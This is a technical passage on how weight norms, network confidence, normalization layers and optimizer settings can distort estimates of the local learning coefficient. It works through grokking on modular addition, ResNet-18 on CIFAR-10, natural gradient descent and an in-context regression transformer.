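| 1 | 0.71 | 0.313 | 0.197 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 8 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 16 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The curvature peaks at a margin of about 1.5 and then falls quickly. Between the second row and the last, doubling the weights removes almost all of the contribution, although every answer stays the same. Scaling the penalty to the weights solved the problem for rescaled ReLU layers, but it does not help here because the network's outputs change as it becomes more confident. If the network can classify all its training data correctly, the pure cross-entropy loss also has no minimum at any finite weight size, so there is no exact LLC for comparison.

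*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports this flattening in a network trained to distinguish between photographs of airplanes and automobiles. Late in training, the margins of all ten tracked examples were rising. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the sensitivities alone also kept rising, but the largest curvature of the loss fell because q(1 − q) shrank faster than the sensitivities grew. A ten-class network behaved the same way. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) explains that, in general, sensitivities grow like a power of the weights, while the cross-entropy factor shrinks exponentially. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) describes the same link, with growing margins forcing the curvature down once all training margins are positive.

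These papers measured curvature, not the LLC, and the LLC estimate depends more on moderately curved directions than on the steepest one. But the factor q(1 − q) multiplies the curvature in all directions, so the effect should also appear in LLC estimates. Squared error has no such factor, since its second derivative with respect to the output is constant.

### What happens when weight decay shrinks the weights

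Weight decay reverses the growth. At each step it removes a small fraction of every weight, so it shrinks larger weights by more, while the gradient of the cross-entropy loss fades as q approaches 1. The two effects balance at some finite margin. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) note in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that the cross-entropy can then level off at a positive value instead of falling toward zero.

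If all the weights shrank in proportion, the margins would shrink too, and a drop in margin from 8 to 4 would raise the contribution in the table from 0.02 to 0.23. In the grokking experiment, however, the estimate fell along with the norm. At least while typical margins stay above 1.5, the loss of confidence would raise the estimate, so it cannot explain the fall.

Smaller weights can also lower the estimate in two ways. The first is through the slope term, which matters at checkpoints that are not minima. Shrinking the margins from 4 to 2 makes the loss much steeper in the direction that raises all of them at once. With the table's settings, that direction's ideal contribution to the estimate drops from 0.04 to −1.5.

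The other is a change in the balance between layers that leaves the outputs unchanged, as in the model with two weights whose product is one. In that model, weight decay lowers the norm and the estimate together, although the exact LLC stays at 1/2 and no new mechanism forms.

### Sampling perpendicular to the gradient

At a 2023 hackathon, two researchers estimated the LLC at 25 checkpoints of a network learning addition modulo 53. To deal with the slope of the loss, they allowed the sampler to move only in directions perpendicular to the gradient at the checkpoint. The loss has no slope in those directions at the checkpoint, so the sampler can't immediately move downhill. The restriction removes little from the estimate, because it excludes one direction among thousands and a quadratic direction contributes at most 1/2.

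The estimates still followed the loss on held-out pairs, so the slope alone is unlikely to produce the pattern. But the restriction does not remove the effects of weight size on curvature, including the change in balance between layers. It also becomes less exact as the samples move away from the checkpoint, because the gradient changes direction.

The same researchers found that in fully trained networks that had learned modular addition, the estimate grew in proportion to p. They also trained networks on a random table of answers, which a network can only memorize because it has no rule except that swapping a and b leaves the answer unchanged. For these networks, the estimate grew roughly in proportion to p², as does the number of answers to memorize. At sizes where both kinds of network trained well, the memorizing networks had higher estimates. This supports the idea that the estimate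 responds to the kind of solution, although the two kinds of network may also have differed in weight norm.

The number of circuits mattered much less. For the largest prime the researchers tried, networks learned between four and seven independent wave circuits, but their estimates were within about 10% of one another. The researchers expected this only at intermediate strengths of regularization. With strong regularization the circuits are small, and a simple statistical model predicted that the coefficient would scale with their number. With weak regularization, it predicted that the estimate would break down. Their explanation therefore implies that the size of the weights helps determine whether the estimate responds to additional circuits.

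A larger sample has not resolved the ambiguity. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and estimated the LLC before and after grokking in the 168 that grokked. Lakkapragada wanted to predict the grokking delay from the change in free energy, which combines the loss and the LLC. The fitted line had the predicted slope but explained little of the variation in the delay. The analysis did not control for the weight norm, a serious gap because Truong and colleagues found that the norm strongly affects the delay. Even a stronger correlation could have arisen because the norm influenced both the delay and the change in free energy.

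### Exact coefficients for quadratic networks

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives exact LLCs for a network with one hidden layer of K neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of its inputs. The network trains on squared error, so it gains nothing from inflating correct logits. If w_j is the vector of weights into neuron j, then output k is

f_k(x) = Σ_j v_kj (w_j · x)².

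Each number enters as a list of p zeros and ones with a single one, so a neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing ones by α² changes nothing, which makes one of the neuron's 3p directions redundant. If the neurons are otherwise in general position and K is not too large, every remaining direction matters and contributes 1/2:

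λ = ½K(3p − 1).

For the memorizing stage, the paper treats the incoming weights as frozen at their random starting values and counts only the directions of the outgoing weights. This gives an LLC between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. In the main experiment p was 53 and K was 1,024, so the predicted LLC is between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing solution.

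These values are in the opposite order to the paper's account of grokking, in which the LLC falls. They are not directly comparable, because freezing the incoming weights gives the coefficient of a smaller model, whereas the sampler perturbs all the weights. The paper notes that a solution with only K′ distinct active neurons would have the lower value ½K′(3p − 1), which is below 27,100 only if K′ is 343 or less. But the estimates at the end of training grew in proportion to K, which suggests that wider networks did not converge to a small solution of fixed size.

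The formula for the generalizing solution also differs from the experiment because it counts every direction that changes the network as a function of arbitrary inputs, while the sampled loss depends only on the outputs for the training pairs. With p = 53 and 40% of the pairs in the training set, there are about 1,120 pairs with 53 outputs each. Keeping all of these roughly 59,500 errors at zero constrains at most that many independent directions. At an ordinary minimum with zero training error, where the loss is quadratic in every direction that changes those outputs, the LLC of the training loss is half the number of these directions, so it is below 30,000. By this count, the formula could hold for the training loss only up to a width of about 376 neurons.

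In the paper's experiments, the final estimate grew linearly with both p and K. This agrees with the formula but is only weak evidence about weight size. The total number of weights, 3pK, is also linear in each, so a change in norm that halved every direction's contribution would leave both relationships linear. The paper interprets the estimates only up to an unknown scale, because the sampler's settings could change them by orders of magnitude.

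The estimate, averaged across 100 random seeds, rose to a peak during training and then declined while training accuracy stayed level and accuracy on held-out pairs climbed. The trace of the Hessian (the sum of the curvatures) followed the estimate until the end of grokking, then started to rise while the estimate kept falling to a plateau. The paper suggests that weight decay was simplifying the representation while the remaining directions grew sharper. But as in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, one can also rise while the other falls because steep directions dominate the trace and moderate ones matter more to the estimate. Neither pattern requires the exact LLC to change.

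Higher learning rates also gave lower peak estimates and a smaller average gap between training and held-out accuracy. The paper suggests, without deriving it, that larger steps steer training away from sharp, high-LLC regions. Part of the effect could also come from a direct limit on curvature. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* found that in large-batch training, the largest curvature rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays near that level. A higher rate therefore limits how sharp the loss can become, whichever solution the network has found.

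Exact values of the learning coefficient could in principle distinguish a change of solution from a change of norm, because their formulas don't depend on the size of the weights. Rescaling the weights can't change the coefficient unless the network reaches a special point, such as one where a neuron's weights vanish. For these networks, however, the formula for the memorizing solution describes a different model, the formula for the generalizing solution overcounts on the training data, and nobody has calibrated the estimates against either.

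Calibration can fail even in simple models. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials to 500 points and got estimates below the theoretical value of about half the degree, with lower estimates for narrower ranges of inputs. Weak curvature is a more likely cause than the paper's explanation, which is that different polynomials can coincide on a limited interval. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so below degree 500 the data fix every coefficient and the exact LLC is the same on any interval. The curvature for the coefficient of x¹⁰, however, is proportional to the average of x²⁰, which is about a million times smaller for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 than between −1 and 1. The estimator misses such weak constraints at ordinary settings.

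### Rescaling a checkpoint or holding its norm fixed

The most direct test uses two checkpoints, one saved before grokking and one after. In the quadratic network, a researcher can rescale each neuron so that its squared incoming norm is twice its squared outgoing norm, which minimises the total norm without changing any output. Any resulting change in the estimate would be an artefact. If rescaling removed most of the gap between the two checkpoints' estimates, the change in balance between layers would account for most of the original fall.

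In a ReLU network without biases that trains on cross-entropy, the researcher can also multiply all the weights by one positive factor, which changes the margins but not the answers. Estimating the LLC over a range of factors would give one curve for the memorizing checkpoint and one for the generalizing checkpoint. If the curves differ when the two networks have the same norm, the difference can't come from the norm alone. A second comparison at equal average margins would show how much of the difference comes from confidence. The researcher should repeat both comparisons at several values of nβ and γ, since a gap that appears at only one setting could depend on the sampler's resolution.

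The alternative is to hold the norm fixed during training, as Truong and colleagues have done. After memorization, they rescaled the weights at each step to keep the total norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking. With p = 59, networks grokked at every norm they tried, but the median delay rose from 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 27,925 steps at 1.3 times. With p = 31, networks held at 0.85 times the usual norm memorized the training pairs but did not grok within the steps allowed. Rescaling only once had little effect because the norm drifted back. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) used the same kind of control while measuring how many dimensions a network's representation uses. Neither study estimated the LLC. If the LLC estimate still fell during grokking at a fixed norm, the usual fall in total norm could not be the cause.

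Even with the total norm fixed, each layer's share of it shifted by up to 0.06 in Truong and colleagues' networks, as much as in ordinary training. The margins can also grow at a constant norm if the new solution uses the weights more efficiently. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks would help with this second problem. In all 20 runs at p = 31, the training loss varied by less than 8% over a window chosen in advance, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%. Estimating the LLC over that window would show what happens to the estimate when a new solution forms while average confidence stays nearly constant. But their optimizer takes steps of fixed length, so the result might not apply to ordinary training.

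*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks can grok addition and subtraction without weight decay while their weight norm grows. A falling estimate would be hard to interpret in this case too, because growing weights flatten the cross-entropy loss. The comparison at equal margins would still be necessary.

The random answer table from the hackathon provides the missing control. A network trained on it with the same weight decay can memorize the answers and then shrink its weights, but there is no general solution for it to learn. If its estimate fell as far as the estimate in modular addition for the same drop in weight norm, the drop in norm would be enough to explain the fall in modular addition.

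## ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: learning rate and batch normalization

Like weight decay, the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient at each step, changes the size of the weights. It also affects how close they come to a minimum. Lau and colleagues measured how the estimated LLC responds to such settings in ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of which are for training.

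Lau and colleagues got lower estimates when they trained with a higher learning rate, smaller batches, higher momentum or stronger L2 regularization. Momentum carries part of each step into the next, and L2 regularization is weight decay applied as a penalty on the training loss. In the experiments on learning rate, batch size and momentum, test accuracy rose as the estimate fell. They conclude that these settings push training toward simpler networks.

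But the settings may instead have changed the norm of the weights, or how far the loss was above a local minimum when training stopped. Either change could lower the estimate even if the solution were no simpler.

### The experiments and their resolution

Lau and colleagues varied one setting at a time and repeated every run with five random seeds.

| Setting varied | Values | Other training settings | Training steps | Sampler steps per chain | Step size ε |
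|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 | 3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 | 2,500 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 | 3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| L2 coefficient | 0 to 0.1 | learning rate 0.0005, batch size 512, momentum 0.9 | 15,000 | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
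| L2 coefficient | 0 to 0.1 | learning rate 0.001, batch size 512, no momentum | 50,000 | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

They also repeated the learning-rate and batch-size experiments with a momentum of 0.9 and got very similar results. The sampler used batches of 2,048 images and a localization strength of γ = 1, and they kept only the last 10% of each chain. Because their estimates are uncalibrated, they compare only models with a shared context. But changing even one setting can alter the norm of the weights or how far the loss is above its floor, so a shared context does not guarantee that the sampler measures both networks at the same resolution.

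The penalty is not the problem here. They set β to 1/log n, so nβ is about 4,600 and the threshold γ/nβ is only about 0.0002, compared with 4.6 for Hoogland and colleagues' language model. The chains, however, were too short to make full use of this. When the penalty is negligible, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · (1 − exp(−ε·nβ·μ·t))

after t sampler steps. For the learning-rate experiment, t is about 2,850 at the midpoint of the samples they kept. A curvature of 1 then contributes 0.46, a curvature of 0.1 contributes 0.12, and a curvature of 0.01 contributes 0.013. An ideal sampler would return 0.49 for the last of these.

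A direction reaches half its maximum contribution at a curvature of about 0.26, more than a thousand times the penalty's threshold. In the L2 experiments, the smaller steps and shorter chains raise this curvature to about 1.6, so estimates from different experiments are not on the same scale. A calibration run could easily fail to reveal the problem, because weakly constrained directions raise the sampled loss only slowly.

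The chain length also determines which changes in curvature affect the estimate. The learning rate limits the largest curvature to about 2 divided by the rate, which is 400 at a rate of 0.005 and 10 at a rate of 0.2. Directions this steep already contribute their full amount, so the limit would hardly change the estimate. A general drop in curvature among directions where it is near or below 1 would lower the estimate considerably.

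### Height above the valley floor

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a small random batch. The gradient is therefore noisy, and the weights keep bouncing around a minimum instead of settling at it. Suppose that the gradient in a direction of curvature μ varies from one example to another with variance σ². With learning rate η and batch size B, the distance from the minimum settles at a variance of ησ²/(Bμ(2 − ημ)). If ημ is small, the average height above the floor in that direction is

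h ≈ ησ² / (4B).

Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size therefore doubles the height. Momentum m has roughly the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 1 − m, so a momentum of 0.9 is similar to making the learning rate about ten times higher.

The same effect appears in large models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) treats training as SGD on a quadratic loss, with a term for the loss that gradient noise adds. Its formula predicts how batch size affects the loss of language models with up to two billion parameters, which an earlier standard formula could not do.

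Height lowers the estimated LLC because the estimator subtracts the checkpoint's own loss. Written in terms of height, the slope term in the one-dimensional formula is

nβ · h · (1 − γ²/(nβμ + γ)²),

so it is never larger than nβh. Take nβ = 20, γ = 100 and a curvature of 5, which gives an estimate of 0.25 at the minimum. At a height of 0.009, the estimate is 0.115. If the learning rate drops tenfold, the height falls to about 0.0009 and the estimate rises to 0.24, although the network computes its answers in the same way.

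For ResNet-18, height can lower the estimate by at most nβ times the training loss, because cross-entropy cannot be negative and the height therefore cannot exceed the loss. With nβ at about 4,600, the limit is 460 at a training loss of 0.1 and 46 at a loss of 0.01. Estimates in the momentum experiment reached several thousand. Lau and colleagues report that the training loss reached zero in most runs and that the estimates still differed. Height may affect the estimates early in training, but it is probably too small to explain the differences that remain once the loss has fallen close to zero.

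The height of the loss at the checkpoint can affect the estimates more in the L2 experiments. Training minimized the cross-entropy plus the penalty, but the sampler used the cross-entropy alone. Where the combined loss has zero gradient, the cross-entropy still decreases in the direction that increases the penalty. The checkpoint is therefore not a minimum of the sampled loss, and a strong penalty can keep the cross-entropy well above zero.

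### Warmup and decay

Many training runs raise the learning rate from near zero to a peak during warmup, then lower it during decay, sometimes after a long stable phase. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) shows that the weights move much less during decay than in the stable phase, both in a language model and in a convolutional image network.

As the learning rate rises during warmup, the weights fluctuate at a loss further above the local minimum, which lowers the LLC estimate. As the rate decays, the weights settle closer to the minimum, so the estimate can rise even if no new mechanism forms. This rise is easy to misread because the loss falls at the same time, and researchers often expect that combination when a network learns something new.

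The size of the effect depends on nβ, which Hoogland and colleagues set to 21.7 for their language model. At that value, a decay phase that lowered the loss by 0.05 only by letting the weights settle could raise the estimate by up to 1.1. That is more than half of the unexplained rise of 1.77 in the model's last training stage.

No published study appears to have isolated this effect by estimating the LLC through a warmup or decay phase. A researcher could copy a checkpoint from the stable phase, lower the copy's learning rate to zero over further training, and compare the LLC estimates for the original and the copy. Ablating the same components in both would show whether a mechanism had changed. Giving every checkpoint the same short decay before estimation would also bring them to similar heights in the loss landscape. This could take a lot of compute for convolutional networks. *Universal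 Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* examines one in which decay had to take up at least 35% of training to match the performance of a standard schedule.

Varying nβ takes less compute. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends estimating the LLC at several values of nβ, fitting a straight line against 1/log(nβ), and taking the intercept. That makes sense at a minimum, where each direction's contribution levels off as nβ grows. The extrapolation would fail at a checkpoint whose loss is well above the minimum, because the height term lowers the estimate in proportion to nβ. The estimate would then keep falling as nβ increases, which would reveal the problem.

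### Why normalization makes the estimate depend on weight size

ResNet-18 has a batch normalization layer after each convolution. For each channel (the output of one filter), the layer subtracts the average over the batch, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. If all the weights of a filter double, the channel's output, average and standard deviation double too, so the normalized result stays the same. Unlike rescaling a ReLU layer, rescaling a filter here requires no compensating change in the next layer.

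Such weights are called scale-invariant. If L(αw) = L(w) for every positive α, then differentiating both sides twice with respect to w gives α²H(αw) = H(w), where H is the Hessian. Therefore

H(αw) = H(w) / α².

Only the direction of w affects the loss, and a step of fixed length perpendicular to w changes that direction less when w is longer. Doubling w therefore divides every curvature by four. With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 50 contributes 0.455 to the estimate. After doubling, its curvature is 12.5 and it contributes 0.357. The exact LLC stays the same, as it does when ReLU layers are rescaled.

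The weak penalty in the ResNet-18 experiments doesn't remove this dependence. With the settings of the learning-rate experiment, dividing a curvature of 1 by four lowers its contribution from 0.46 to 0.24, because the samples spread more slowly. In directions that the loss barely constrains, the sampler's noise moves each weight by about 0.024 over a chain. Under a common initialization, weights in the widest layers of a ResNet-18 start with a typical size of about 0.02. The noise is therefore about as large as these initial weights, and its effect on the loss depends heavily on how much the weights have grown since.

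Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, extended the curvature result to networks in which only some weights are scale-invariant. They proved that when those weights are multiplied by α, the largest curvature of the whole network is at least 1/α² times the largest curvature over those weights before the scaling. When they shrank the scale-invariant weights of a trained ResNet-50, a deeper network in the same family as ResNet-18, the largest curvature rose rapidly, in line with this bound.

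### The effective learning rate

Scale invariance also ties the weights' size to the learning rate. As Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, explain, the loss doesn't change along the direction of w, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, a plain SGD step then always makes the weights longer:

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L‖².

The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is inversely proportional to the length of the weights, so we can write its size as G/‖w‖. A gradient step with learning rate η has length ηG/‖w‖ and rotates the weights by about ηG/‖w‖². The ratio η/‖w‖², called the effective learning rate, determines how fast the direction of the weights changes.

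If G stays constant and there is no weight decay, ‖w‖² eventually grows like ηG√(2t) over t steps, so the curvature is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The learning rates in the ResNet-18 experiment differ by a factor of 40, so the curvatures could differ by as much. The real difference is probably smaller, because G falls as the network fits its training data. Smaller batches also increase ‖w‖, because noisier gradients are larger on average, and so does momentum, because it makes the steps larger.

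Weight decay counteracts the growth. If it removes a fraction ηκ of the weights at each step, the shrinkage balances the growth when

‖w‖² = G · √(η/(2κ)), and the effective learning rate is √(2ηκ)/G.

Quadrupling either the weight decay κ or the learning rate η doubles the effective learning rate, but raising κ doubles the curvature while raising η halves it. The norm takes about 1/(4ηκ) steps to approach its new balance, which is 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. If the learning rate falls quickly toward zero, the norm has little time to change, so the drop should change the estimate mainly through height.

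For optimizers such as Adam and Muon, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, the relevant ratio is η/‖w‖. In *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested its importance in a language model with 4.7 billion parameters, 110 million of them active at a time. They compared ordinary weight decay, which lets the norms change, with a method that resets each block of weights to a fixed norm after every step. Under the same schedule, the two methods produced different loss curves. When they adjusted the learning rates so that both methods had the same ratio in every block at every step, the curves differed by only a few thousandths, although the norms still differed.

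Yu and colleagues did not estimate the LLC, but their matched runs would be well suited to it. If networks that learn at the same pace have different estimates, the norm is a likely cause. During the stable phase with weight decay, the norm grew, so the effective learning rate fell even though the learning rate was constant. In transformers, however, a block's output is usually added to those of earlier blocks before normalization, so its weights are only approximately scale-invariant.

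### Which explanation fits the ResNet-18 results

The network's confidence could also affect the estimate. No normalization layer follows the output layer, so the margins can keep growing, and large margins flatten the cross-entropy loss. With a higher learning rate or momentum, training gets further in the same number of steps, which probably produces larger margins. The table compares the expected effects with the results.

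| Change in training | Observed estimate | Expected from height | Expected from the norm of normalized layers | Expected from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Smaller batches | lower | lower | lower | unclear |
| Higher momentum | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Stronger L2 regularization | lower | lower | higher | higher |

(The column on confidence assumes typical margins above about 1.5.)

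The L2 results are the most informative because the expected effects differ. Li and colleagues found that stronger weight decay led to sharper endpoints in a five-layer network with batch normalization, as expected when scale-invariant weights shrink. This alone would raise the estimate, but Lau and colleagues' estimates fell, so something else, such as height or a simpler solution, must have outweighed it in ResNet-18. In the other experiments, the norm alone predicts the observed direction, and it can still affect the estimate after the training loss has reached zero.

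The gains in test accuracy show that the settings changed what the networks computed. Rescaling a normalized layer doesn't change the network's outputs, and multiplying all of a classifier's logits to make it more confident doesn't change its answers, so neither can improve accuracy. But the change that improved accuracy may not be what lowered the estimate. Lau and colleagues plot the estimate, the test accuracy and the training loss, but not the weight norms or margins, so we can't tell from their results which of these changes lowered the estimate.

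A researcher could easily attempt this separation by rescaling every normalized filter in the trained networks to a common norm, updating the averages that batch normalization stores for use after training, and estimating the LLC again. These changes would leave the networks' outputs the same. If the gap in LLC estimates between learning rates disappeared, the difference in filter norms would explain it.

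### An exponentially growing learning rate

One can also change the norm throughout training without changing the function. If scale-invariant weights are c times larger, their gradient is c times smaller, so the learning rate must be c² times larger to turn them through the same angle. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηκ at each step. Li and Arora proved that plain SGD can omit this shrinkage if the learning rate is instead multiplied by 1/(1 − ηκ)² at each step. The weights then grow exponentially, but their direction, and therefore the network's function, is the same as in the ordinary run. Li and Arora proved a similar result for SGD with momentum and used it to train a 32-layer residual network successfully while multiplying the learning rate by 1.481 every epoch (one pass through the training data).

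Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, used this method to test measures researchers use to predict how well a trained network will do on new data. They proved that, in a version combining a growing learning rate with changing weight decay, the weights after t steps are ρ^(−t) times those of the ordinary run, for a chosen ρ slightly below 1. The two networks compute the same function at every step.

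The test used a fully connected network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. The network normalizes the output of every hidden layer, and its last layer stays fixed, so all the trained weights are scale-invariant. As the learning rate grew faster, the test error stayed near 10%, but several measures rose by many orders of magnitude. These included the path norm, which sums products of squared weights along every route through the network, and PAC-Bayes measures, which relate the size of the weights to the size of random perturbations.

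Zhang and Louis did not apply the test to the LLC. The curvature formula predicts that the exact LLC would stay the same while an estimate with fixed sampler settings would fall toward zero. With ρ = 0.999, the weights after about 2,300 steps are ten times larger than in the ordinary run. A curvature of 50 then becomes 0.5, and with nβ = 20 and γ = 100 its contribution to the estimate drops from 0.455 to 0.045. Scaling the sampler's noise and penalty to match the size of the weights should remove the difference. Because the two networks compute the same function at every step, this would be a much cleaner test than comparing ordinary runs with different learning rates.

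Ordinary training also produces large differences in norm. Zhang and Louis trained three kinds of image classifier with seven learning rates and two optimizers. Their weight-norm measure typically differed by a factor of about 2.4 between runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. For scale-invariant weights, this means a roughly sixfold difference in curvature. In a ResNet-50 trained with Adam, the norm kept growing after the network had classified all its training images correctly, whereas with SGD and momentum it stayed roughly level. An LLC estimate could therefore drift downward under Adam long after the network had fit its training data.

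*Minor interpretability exploration 4*, a short forum post, estimated the LLC in toy models with layer normalization, which normalizes across the features of one example instead of across a batch. The post reports nothing unusual, since large drops in the loss coincided with large rises in the estimate. But this doesn't test whether scale affects the estimate, because the function changes whenever the loss drops.

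### Natural gradient descent compared with SGD

The choice of optimizer can change the estimate too. Natural gradient descent (NGD) multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the network's predictions are to moving the weights in each direction. It therefore takes larger steps than SGD in directions where the predictions are insensitive. In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) expected these larger steps to carry the weights out of highly degenerate regions and so lead to a higher LLC.

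They trained fully connected and small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and estimated the LLC after every epoch. Networks trained with NGD had higher estimates over a range of sizes, and also a higher Hessian trace. In practice, NGD adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the Fisher matrix before inverting it, and a larger multiple makes the method more like SGD. Increasing this multiple lowered NGD's estimates, as they had predicted.

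In another experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with SGD until its estimate levelled off, then continued training one copy with SGD and another with NGD. The estimate often rose after the switch to NGD, while under SGD it stayed level or rose more slowly. When the two copies behaved alike, raising NGD's learning rate made its estimate climb faster and level off at a higher value. Lau and colleagues found the opposite for SGD, so a higher learning rate does not lower the estimate under every optimizer.

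To test whether larger steps alone could explain the rise, they increased the SGD learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 at the point where the copies separated. The estimate did not rise, and they concluded that the direction of NGD's steps caused the rise. This control has two weaknesses. The loss fell sharply after the learning rate increased, so the network had still been far from a minimum even though its estimate was steady. A higher SGD learning rate also tends to leave the weights at a loss further above the minimum, which could have hidden a rise from another cause.

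Height is unlikely to explain NGD's higher estimates. NGD's larger steps in flat directions should leave the weights higher above the floor in those directions, which would lower the estimate. Weight size remains a possible explanation, because the researchers recorded the losses and the size of the updates but not the weight norms. NGD could have left a different balance between layers or smaller margins, and either could raise the estimate. If the gap remained after rescaling both networks to the same balance between layers and the same average margin, the evidence that NGD found a less degenerate solution would be much stronger.

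## In-context regression: shrinking layer-normalization weights

In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, the estimated LLC falls for 280,000 training steps while the loss barely changes. Over the same steps, many of the network's weights shrink nearly to zero. The shrinkage could make the solution more degenerate, lower the estimate without changing the exact LLC, or be part of a new way of computing the answer.

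The network predicts the outputs of linear functions from examples in its input. Each input sequence has its own hidden vector t of four random numbers and contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where x is also a vector of four random numbers and y is t · x plus noise. The network predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Because t is new in every sequence, the network has to infer it from those pairs, which is called in-context learning. The loss is the mean squared error over all positions. The network has two transformer blocks with four attention heads each, and 51,717 parameters in total.

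Training lasted 500,000 steps, which Hoogland and colleagues divided into five stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | predicts roughly zero for every input |
| 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learns to use the examples |
| 3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | final layer-normalization weights shrink; errors grow on large inputs |
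| 4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
| 5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | no significant change found |

The two falls add up to 56.4, more than a third of the rise in stage 2. If the loss is roughly quadratic, each direction contributes at most 1/2 to the estimate, so at least 113 directions must have lost some or all of their contribution. When the sampling was repeated with different seeds, the estimates had an average standard deviation of 4.2, which could account for the small rise in stage 5 but not for the falls. Networks trained from five different seeds all went through the same five stages.

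### How a vanished weight can free other parameters

Each transformer block reads and updates a vector of 64 numbers per token, called the residual stream. Before a block reads the vector, a layer-normalization layer normalizes it, multiplies each entry by a learned weight s and adds a learned shift c.

In stages 3 and 4, most of the weights s in the last of these layers went to zero, as did many of the weights that turn its output into the prediction. In stage 4, the collapse spread to earlier layers, especially the one before the first attention block. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the estimate.

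In their argument, the next layer multiplies each entry of the vector by a column of k weights, one for each of the layer's outputs. If s is zero for an entry, that entry equals the constant c for every input. If c is also zero, the column can take any values without affecting the output. Each parameter that stops affecting the output lowers the exact LLC by 1/2, so one layer-normalization weight shrinking to zero could lower it by k/2 while the network still computes the same function.

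This count is slightly too high. Before s reaches zero, one parameter is already redundant, because doubling s and c and halving the column leaves the output unchanged. After s reaches zero, its value still matters, because any nonzero value would let the entry through again. The net reduction is therefore at most (k − 1)/2.

For the first attention block, k is 192 (64 each for the queries, keys and values), so a single vanished weight could lower the exact LLC by up to 95.5, more than the entire observed fall. In the final layer, where the collapse is most pronounced, the loss depends on only one output, so k is 1. By this count, the collapse of the final layer's own weights leaves the exact LLC unchanged.

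The figure for the first attention block is also a loose upper bound. The block's input is the sum of an embedded token, which has five degrees of freedom, and one of 16 position vectors, so it spans at most 21 of the 64 dimensions. Most of the input's entries duplicate information in the others, so many changes to a column already had no independent effect. The exact LLC would fall only if enough weights vanished to reduce the number of independent dimensions the block receives.

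Hoogland and colleagues make similar arguments about other parts of the network. The token embedding almost loses one of its five dimensions, which eventually explains only 2.9% of the variance just after the embedding, compared with about 24% for each of the others. The position vectors also come to occupy fewer dimensions. Several attention heads come to attend to fixed earlier positions whatever the tokens contain, which could free up some parameters if a head consistently ignores some positions. But the collapse of the embedding and the attention heads began in stage 2, when the estimate was still rising, though more slowly than before.

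The paper acknowledges that these arguments require the weights to go exactly to zero, whereas trained weights only become small, and in several intermediate layers not even very small. Other changes might account for some of the fall in the estimate. The paper shows that the collapse and the fall happened together, and the theory makes a connection plausible, but this doesn't establish that the collapse caused the fall.

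### An estimation artefact from the same collapse

The shrinking weights can also lower the estimate without changing the exact LLC. For example, an entry of the final layer that the network doesn't use may have a layer-normalization weight s and feed the prediction only through a weight u, which is zero. If the normalized entry has variance 1 and is independent of the others, changing s and u raises the loss by s²u², evaluated at their new values. The exact LLC of this term is 1/2 whether s is 1 or 0.

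At this model's settings, nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3, an ideal sampler would return about 0.43 when s is 1 and 0.13 when s is 0, even though the output is the same in both cases. If all 64 entries of the final layer changed this way independently, the estimate would fall by about 20, roughly a third of the observed fall. The true effect is probably smaller, because the entries are correlated and the network still uses some of them.

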